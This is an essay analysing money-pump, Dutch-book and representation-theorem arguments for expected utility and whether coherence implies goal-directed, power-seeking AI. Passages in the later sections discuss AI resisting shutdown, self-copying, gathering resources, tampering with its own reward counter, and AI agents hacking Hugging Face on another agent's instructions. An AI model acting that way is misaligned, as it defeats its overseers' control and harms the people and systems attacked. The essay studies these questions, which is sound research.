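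Gustafsson's objections are serious if the question is whether resolute agents are rational, but they don't show that such agents lose anything. A resolute Mr S. still violates the axioms. He keeps the full professorship when refusing the assistant professorship is part of his plan, but takes the assistant professorship when only those two jobs are on offer. So an argument from "this agent avoids exploitation" to "this agent maximises expected utility" has to rule out resolute choice, and it can't do so by pointing to losses.

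### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. De Finetti's result about probabilities that don't add up is the simplest case. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also gives one for conditional probability. Suppose a forecaster prices three kinds of ticket, each paying $1 if it wins:

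- 60 cents for a ticket on rain
- 70 cents for a ticket on strong wind if it rains, with a refund if it stays dry
- 20 cents for a ticket on rain and strong wind together

The combined ticket should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 cents. A bookmaker sells her ten rain tickets and ten conditional tickets for $13, and buys ten combined tickets from her for $2. She loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without wind.

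Dutch book arguments assume that a person will buy or sell bets at her stated prices, and that her price for a package of bets is the sum of the separate prices. Rhoda doesn't price packages this way. She values a bet that pays $100 on heads at $25, and one that pays $100 on tails at $25. She wouldn't sell both at those prices, because together they pay out $100 for certain and she would lose $50. She would ask $75 for the first bet she sold and $25 for the second. Her degrees of belief are ordinary probabilities, one half for each side. A Dutch book argument is about degrees of belief, so it gives her no reason to change her preferences.

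Yudkowsky's essay presents the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. In the theorem, an agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for each thing it might observe. Each policy has an expected utility in each possible state of the world. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. If there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent may choose between policies at random, then a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

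For example, a farmer can choose between a crop with utility 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, a crop with utility 0 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one, and a hardy crop with utility 4 in either. The hardy crop is never the best choice, whatever the probability of a wet year, because the crop suited to the likelier kind of year always has an expected utility of at least 5. The hardy crop is also dominated, because tossing a coin to choose between the other two gives an expected utility of 5 in both kinds of year. If the hardy crop had utility 6, it would be undominated, and it would be the best choice when wet and dry years are equally likely.

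The theorem therefore shows how to treat uncertainty about the state, but only once we have a utility for each policy in each state. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that having these utilities presupposes complete and transitive preferences. The example also relies on valuing a coin toss between 10 and 0 at 5, which is the expected utility rule for known chances. Rhoda would value that toss at 2.5, so she could plant the hardy crop without thinking that any alternative was better. The complete class theorem is a good argument for someone who already maximises expected utility when the probabilities are given, but it can't show that anyone should do so.

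Rohin Shah agrees that the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, but thinks it is harmless not to say so. Thornley disagrees, because those two axioms are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

### The egg and the album

Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend with a money pump. In a case based on Thornley's, a collector owns a Fabergé egg and could swap it for her long-lost wedding album. She has a preferential gap between the two, meaning that she prefers neither and that a few dollars more or less on either side wouldn't change this.

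Someone who hasn't yet made up her mind between two options doesn't necessarily have a gap in her preferences. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers it has never added. The collector has a gap only if she would still rank neither option above the other after comparing them.

A possible pump for her, suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang in 1997, has two steps. A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg minus a dollar.

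- At the first step, she can keep A or go on.
- At the second step, she can take B or A−.

She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may pass up A. She doesn't prefer B to A− either, so she may then take A−, although she could have had A. But her preferences don't force her to do this, whereas Mr S.'s preferences led him to pay at the first offer.

In 2023 Thornley proposed a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. This policy removes the danger. Once the collector has turned down A, she may not take A−, so she takes B.

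He also argues that the policy never requires her to act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what is coming, and she can use backward induction. Suppose she has turned down X and now faces Y and Z, and the policy excludes Y because Y is worse than X. This could conflict with her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and with foresight she would have taken X.

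Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents are exploitable unless they maximise expected utility. There are money-pump arguments, but they rely on assumptions, and the one for completeness assumes that agents won't follow a policy like the one he proposes. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms presuppose completeness. This is correct for the axioms that the VNM theorem needs, but the pump against cycles of strict preferences and the lock against outright reversals support weaker requirements without assuming completeness. A collector with many gaps in their preferences therefore still has to avoid such cycles and reversals.

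### Gustafsson's pump for gaps

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump fails, though for a different reason. He thinks the collector should keep the egg at the first step, because going on might leave her with something worse and can't lead to anything she prefers. He then uses this caution against her. She owns the egg and knows that a dealer will make these offers in order, stopping when she accepts one:

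1. keep the egg and pay $1
2. keep the egg and pay $2
3. swap the egg for the album
4. swap the egg for the album and pay $1

She has no preference at the fourth offer, so she might accept or refuse it. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, when accepting would give her the album for nothing, and it couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album. Being cautious, she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for the egg and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg she already had.

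Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump. If the collector has refused the album when it was free, she won't take it with a $1 charge, so she keeps the egg at the fourth offer. Since she knows this, she can safely refuse all four offers.

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers a similar rule, which is to follow one's plan unless one prefers not to. It objects that breaking this rule would not be irrational. By the fourth offer, the free album is no longer available, and the collector doesn't prefer the egg to the album minus $1. It is unclear why an offer she can no longer accept should matter.

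This objection is weaker than the one against resolute choice. Rhoda can keep to her plan only by acting against a preference, while the collector's policy only settles a choice that her preferences leave open, and something has to settle it. Gustafsson thinks the collector must take precautions even if she is certain how she would choose later. But if she knows that she follows the policy, it is hard to see why she should pay to protect herself from breaking it. At most, his argument could show that her preferences alone don't protect her.

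### Trading across the gaps

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that he would offer an agent with preferential gaps trades between options where it had no preference, in whichever direction helped complete a cycle. The agent would have no reason to object to these trades.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example in which Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and three fewer apples than she started with. If her preferences have gaps, so that she neither prefers nor is indifferent between a bundle with more apples and one with more oranges, no single trade goes against her preferences.

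Under Thornley's policy, she would refuse the last trade because she has already turned down 8 apples and 1 orange. She would keep 2 apples and 2 oranges, which is not worse than what she started with. But if she had skipped the second trade and accepted the third, she would have had 3 apples and 2 oranges. The policy depends only on options she has already turned down, so it doesn't stop her from missing better ones that are still to come. To avoid that, she has to compare whole plans in advance and discard any that would lead to something worse than another plan would.

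Yudkowsky also asked for an example of what an agent would actually do that is incoherent and yet not dominated. He suspected that Thornley's defence worked only for things like rocks, which never lose anything because they want nothing. But an example is not hard to construct. Suppose the collector swaps what she has only for something she prefers. If she has the egg, she refuses the album plus a dollar, and if she has the album, she refuses the egg plus a dollar. A utility function that fits both refusals would have to give the egg at least as much utility as the album plus a dollar, and the album at least as much as the egg plus a dollar. That is impossible if she likes dollars. Yet if each refusal is the only choice she faces, neither is a mistake by her own lights. (One could give "the egg she already owns" a utility of its own, but finer descriptions of this kind can rescue almost any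 behaviour.)

### Does the policy complete the agent's preferences?

Another objection is that the policy in effect gives the collector complete preferences. Once she has turned down the egg, she will always choose the album over the egg minus $1. If preferring one thing to another just means reliably choosing it, she then prefers the album.

Thornley accepts this for that definition of preference, but suggests a more demanding one, on which someone who prefers the album should also take opportunities to raise her chance of getting the album instead of the egg minus $1. The policy doesn't require this. He adds that even on the simpler definition, the collector fills a gap only when she meets a choice that calls for it, and doesn't have to fill them all in advance.

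Chance events make the objection stronger. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice the collector gets. After heads she can take the egg, or the album minus $1, and after tails she can take the album, or the egg minus $1. If she would pay the dollar in both cases, she faces an even chance of the album or the egg, minus $1. Never paying would give her the same chances without losing the dollar. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because she hasn't turned anything down before the toss. She needs a plan that covers both results, and after heads she must keep to it partly because of what she would have done after tails.

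One of Thornley's critics argues that in a world full of such chance events, an agent has to complete its preferences in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley answers that an agent with a model of its future choices can plan around them, and that an agent without one can't attribute the loss to its preferences. This seems right but incomplete. The collector can avoid dominated plans in any problem she foresees without ranking the egg against the album once and for all. But the more choices a plan covers, the more gaps in her preferences it has to fill, and it has to fill them consistently. If she treated her whole life as a single problem, her behaviour could be very hard to distinguish from that of someone with complete preferences.

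### Without uncertainty

The pump against Mr S. uses only sure outcomes, so it also applies to an agent that faces no uncertainty. It applies especially well to Shah's perfect predictor, because the argument requires an agent that knows every offer in advance, and the predictor would. The pumps against preferential gaps don't need uncertainty either. But an agent that faces no uncertainty can also use Thornley's policy, and can plan more easily than the collector because it doesn't have to coordinate its choices across different results of a coin toss.

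The argument for independence doesn't carry over to a perfectly informed agent. The lock is worth paying for only if a chance event comes between the payment and the later choice. An agent that knows how every toss will land knows how much money it would get by switching or not switching, and takes the larger sum. It also can't be Dutch-booked if it prices every ticket at exactly what the ticket will pay. With only one possible state, the complete class theorem reduces to the statement that an undominated policy is one with the highest utility in that state, which presupposes the ranking of outcomes. For such an agent, the threat of exploitation supports at most a consistent ranking, and supports a complete one only if the agent can't plan around the gaps in its ranking.

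## Inferring goals from coherence: the argument about advanced AI

Several AI researchers have used arguments about coherence to predict that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, protect themselves and gather resources. Steve Omohundro made this prediction in a March 2008 conference talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He argued that unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

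Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences cause needless loss. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. Competitors in a market or an ecosystem exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but a system that can rewrite its own code has reason to look for all of them and remove them if this doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro concludes that in the limit such a system will behave like a rational economic agent, and that it will protect its utility function from changes and try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal.

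Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, set out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and related essays, is more about what people can foresee. He expects strong optimisation to remove any inconsistency that is easy enough for humans to spot, so we shouldn't expect to predict one. His version allows for inconsistencies that are too hard to find.

Together, the two versions give roughly this argument:

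1. A capable system does not needlessly lose things it values.
2. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms is liable to lose such things needlessly.
3. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility.
4. So a capable system chooses as if it maximised expected utility.
5. Its utility depends on how the world turns out.
6. For most utilities of that kind, it helps to keep running and to gain resources.
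7. So a capable system will try to keep running and gain resources, even at people's expense.

Step 3 is the representation theorem. Step 2 relies on money pumps and their disputed assumptions, and is easily mistaken for part of the theorem. Omohundro himself attributes to the expected utility theorem the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility can be exploited. Elliott Thornley's February 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* criticises a version of the argument that combines steps 2 and 3.

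Step 1 is a prediction about what engineers, or the systems themselves, will manage to fix. Alex Turner's work gives step 6 some mathematical support. No theorem supports step 5. Omohundro builds it into his definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. His chess robot shows why this step matters. If the robot's utility is the number of wins recorded in its memory, it doesn't need to play chess, because it can change the number.

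### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah published his objection in late 2018. He accepts the theorems, but he thinks they describe how an agent that already has goals should handle uncertainty, and do not show that an agent has goals. For any behaviour, his policy construction gives a utility function over complete histories that fits it, so step 4 rules nothing out without some restriction on the utilities.

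Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". It's hard to see how anyone could exploit them, because they don't seem to value anything they could lose. Such a system could even be intelligent, in that it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, and an argument that relies on it should state it as a premise. He also thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems.

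In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019), Richard Ngo replied to an example like Omohundro's circular drive that, if utilities are assigned to whole histories, the driver may simply want a round trip.

Ngo points out that assigning utilities only to states of the world at a single moment excludes ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The world does not have to contain enough information at any single moment to tell whether she has succeeded. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident his definitions were useful, although he still stood by the broad point.

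*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (December 2019) offers a better test than whether some utility function fits. Under this test, a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A chess program passes because asking which move would help it win is easier than working through its code. The twitching robot fails because "it twitches again" is a much shorter description that lets us predict its behaviour just as well.

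Shah replied that passing this test doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, yet they needn't worry about the laptops taking over. The test also requires a good prediction of the system's behaviour, so it's of limited use for a system that nobody has built yet. It's still better than checking only whether a utility function fits the behaviour, because it gives no credit for a function that simply copies the behaviour.

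### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, gave the most developed reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (25 March 2021). She accepts that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely, and that it constrains behaviour when combined with what is going on inside the agent. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits the twitching robot. But if the robot's actual preferences are different and conflict with each other, it still has a reason to change.

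In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something that seems no better than the $5 membership. Perhaps it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its user to have a gym and money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one deal to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

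Grace expects the repaired agent to resemble the original one. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a number such as twelve, rather than start to value one peculiar sequence of trades or adopt an unrelated goal. An agent that no longer works against itself also gets more done. She therefore thinks that making an agent more coherent will usually make it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

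AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace wrote two weeks later, lists the conditions an agent must meet before it will resolve an inconsistency in its preferences. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, take the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Grace concludes that, for all anyone knows, the pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter. Humans, for example, have had a very long time to become coherent and still make Allais's choices.

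The third condition is less trivial than it looks. Someone who has paid to trade her way back to where she started has lost money, but she preferred each trade when she made it. If her preferences conflict, it isn't obvious why her dislike of losing money should outweigh her approval of the trades. An agent could also find a simpler fix, such as Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down. That policy would prevent some losses without giving the agent a utility function.

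Ngo objected instead that nobody has explained what the "preferences" inside a real system are. He compared expected utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor shouldn't design an artificial liver to maximize them. Another commenter replied that such a number would still greatly help a doctor decide whom to treat first. Both seem right to me, because a rough measure can help predict which way a system will change, which is what Grace needs, and still be a poor guide to designing one.

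In the discussion that followed, Grace and Shah agreed on most of this, including that coherence may turn an agent that weakly has goals into one that strongly has them. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. In 2021 he thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

### A resource that the agent does not waste

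John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks coherence arguments make more sense once we notice that they assume a resource, such as money, that the agent generally wants more of, at least as a means to other things. This resource is used to measure the agent's preferences. An agent prefers X to Y if it will spend some of the resource to get from Y to X. It fails to maximise expected utility if, whatever happened, it could have reached the same state by spending strictly less.

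Suppose a delivery robot drives from the depot to a shop, then to a bank, and back to the depot. If the outcomes are locations and the resource is battery charge, the robot has wasted charge, because it could have stayed at the depot. Specifying the outcomes and the resource this way gives the axioms content, though it doesn't reveal which location the robot likes best. It also answers part of Shah's objection, because an observer who measures everything in battery charge can no longer explain the round trip as something the robot wanted for its own sake.

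But we ruled out that excuse only by deciding that trips don't count as outcomes and that the robot wants to save its battery. The twitching robot may not conserve anything. Wentworth's assumption is also weaker than what step 7 needs, because avoiding waste doesn't imply seeking more resources. For example, a hiker who never wastes water has no particular reason to seize a lake.

Resources may matter for so many goals because events far away usually depend on only a few things nearby, an explanation Turner finds promising. In a strategy game, units and buildings come and go, and in the long run a player's position depends mostly on a few resource counts. Players who want very different final positions therefore compete for the same gold. This argument depends on how the game works and applies only to players who care about what happens later.

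### Training that grades results

Yudkowsky later replied to Shah in a comment under Shah's post. The replies mention RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a way of training language models whose name became common only after late 2024, so this part of the exchange came at least six years after the post.

Yudkowsky argues that Shah misses how the argument works in practice, because almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that spend resources going in circles. Evolution also selects against such behavior in animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked outcomes. Someone could always say that the agent wanted to go in circles, but this doesn't change which strategies training will select.

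Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, answers that the argument then has two parts. The first gives a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the second connects this to dangerous behaviour in very competent agents. He accepts Yudkowsky's point about training as a good way to supply the first part, and notes that developers already train AI like this. But that point is a premise about developers and their methods, and the coherence arguments do not contain it. Another commenter objects that the phrase "coherence arguments" has always covered this kind of reasoning too. That is a dispute about terminology, and the premise needs evidence either way.

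Byrnes illustrates the gap with a class of teenagers who play a pretend stock market. They want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care about ending up with the most fake money, so they pass up huge opportunities for profit. One reply was that these teenagers would soon run out of money, and anyone who traded sensibly would dominate the market. Byrnes grants that markets have this effect up to a point. The dispute about AI, however, is over whether systems will care almost entirely about outcomes.

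Of these replies, Yudkowsky's seems the strongest for systems that people actually build, because it relies on a checkable claim about training instead of a definition. Its weak point is the inference from what the trainer grades to what the system wants. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the same two reasons to expect utility maximisers, competition and reinforcement learning. But Levine also warns that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when it later works in a different environment. Training could therefore produce a consistent ranking of the results that appear in training without determining what the system will do elsewhere.

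### Counting utility functions

In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner found a way to make step 6 precise. He takes a utility function and considers every way of reassigning its numbers to the outcomes.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose one of three others. Four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest utility in 6 of these, and an outcome that requires staying on gets it in the other 18. If we know nothing about the robot's preferences and treat all 24 assignments as equally likely, the chance that it prefers to stay on is three quarters. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the chance would be 99 per cent.

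Turner connects this kind of counting to the VNM theorem. Because coherent preferences and their utility function determine each other, relabelling the outcomes changes both in the same way. So wherever his earlier theorems show that most utility functions favour keeping options open, most coherent preferences do too. Turner concludes that in such settings coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open.

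The result no longer holds if the outcomes are complete histories of actions and observations. Suppose the robot presses one of two keys at each of three steps, and the first key decides whether it switches off. The later keys do nothing once it is off, but they still form part of the history. There are eight histories, four that begin with switching off and four with staying on. The best history is equally likely to be in either group, so knowing that the robot is coherent doesn't help us predict which key it will press first.

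This comparison shows most clearly what the two sides disagree about, because the robot and its abilities are the same in both cases and only the description of outcomes changes. It also shows what Shah's deterministic-universe argument can leave out. My example contains no uncertainty, and a ranking is enough to produce the 75 per cent if we also assume something about which rankings are likely.

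The argument depends mostly on that assumption, but nobody draws an AI system's preferences at random from all possible relabellings. If developers reward a robot for switching off on request, the assignments that favour being off may be much more common than 6 in 24. Turner notes that different ways of specifying preferences, such as writing a utility function over a few features or imitating human judgements, will probably produce different incentives in practice. Coherence is also evidence that an agent will stay on only if coherent agents are more likely to do so than incoherent ones, which depends on what incoherent agents do.

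### From whole histories to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning uses a form of utility between utility over final states and utility over whole histories. The agent receives a number, called a reward, at each step and tries to maximise the expected total. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described this way. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences can be described this way.

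They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If these satisfy the VNM axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). We could define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened. For a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t added at the start. The axiom requires that, for every step t, there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that

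u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

So adding the same first step to two lotteries may shrink the difference between them but never reverses it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom purely in terms of preferences. When γ(t) = 1, for example, the agent must be indifferent between a 50–50 lottery over t·A and B and a 50–50 lottery over t·B and A.

The sum of rewards follows quickly. If we let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0, the equation becomes

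u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where the reward r(t) is the utility of the step t alone. Applying this repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)·r(t₂) + γ(t₁)·γ(t₂)·r(t₃) + … for a whole history. Preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier found a series of conditions, each stronger than the one before.

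| Added to the VNM axioms | What it requires | Utility of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No link between histories | Any number for each history |
| Memorylessness | The past never changes the ranking of what comes next | Each step adds a reward and multiplies the value of everything after it |
| Additivity | The past also never changes how much later steps matter | The plain sum of the rewards |
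| Path-obliviousness | Only the start and end states matter | The end state's value minus the start state's value |

Chess fits the last row because only the result counts, but gymnastics does not, because the judges score the whole routine. The goal of Ngo's author fits the formula of Bowling and colleagues but not a plain sum. The only reward comes if somebody reads the book in year 1,000, and any year without a reader has γ = 0, which makes all later years worthless.

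Some reasonable goals do not fit even the weaker conditions. Suppose a robot should turn opposite ways at two junctions, and it doesn't matter which way it turns first. Its preferred second turn depends on its first, so no fixed reward for the second turn works. Including the first turn in the description of the robot's current state solves the problem, which is another case where a more detailed description allows an axiom to hold.

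Limits on averages can cause a different problem by making preferences violate independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while averaging at most one late arrival a day. It prefers a plan that earns $100 with one late arrival to a plan that earns $400 with two, because the second breaks the limit. Now suppose each plan is mixed half and half with a day off. The second mixture averages $200 and one late arrival, so it meets the limit and beats the first mixture's $50. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that such constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis. An engineer might still want a limit like this for safety.

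These axioms add structure to the utility function, but they don't establish step 5. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward for following the policy fits any policy that depends only on the current state. This is much like Shah's construction, and it means the twitching robot can maximise a sum of rewards, one for each twitch. Path-obliviousness would exclude rewards for the twitches themselves if the state keeps no record of them, but only by assuming that the agent cares about where it ends up. Bowling and colleagues also allow the preferences to belong to the designer, in which case the theorem describes what the designer wants rather than what the trained agent wants.

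### What would count as evidence

Each version of the argument adds its own premise to the theorem, and different observations bear on each.

| Version | Premise it adds | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | The system has a goal in the world and can repair its own inconsistencies | Whether a system that sees a conflict in its choices revises them |
| Grace | It has something like preferences, and repairs are worth their cost | Whether repairs make its choices consistent in general or only block one particular loss |
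| Wentworth | It conserves some resource in every situation | Whether it saves money, time or computing power without an instruction to do so |
| Yudkowsky on training | Developers grade results, and the consistency this produces carries over to new situations | Its rankings on tasks unlike those in training |
| Turner | Its utilities concern states of the world, and no relabelling is much likelier than the rest | What trained systems turn out to value |
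| Sum of rewards | The past does not change the ranking of what comes next | Its choices in the same situation after different histories |

Language models show somewhat consistent rankings in experiments, but consistent rankings are relevant mainly to step 4. A better way to learn whether a system aims at an outcome is to change what its actions do and see whether it adapts. Levine describes a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder. An agent that wanted a warm room and knew about the new wiring would keep the air conditioner off.

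Tests like this can reveal a lot if we already know the agent's goal. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains, shows that if the agent's utility is given, its near-optimal responses to enough changes of this kind determine an approximate causal model of the relevant part of its environment. Without that or some other assumption, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, much as Nora's bets fit more than one belief about her health.

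Evidence from inside the system can help narrow these down. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking the AI platform Hugging Face. Investigators could read transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to do it, and by Levine's account the goal had come from another AI agent, not from any human. The agents were certainly pursuing an outcome, but if an agent's goals can change with the messages it receives, a utility function fitted to its choices on one task may predict very little about its choices on the next.
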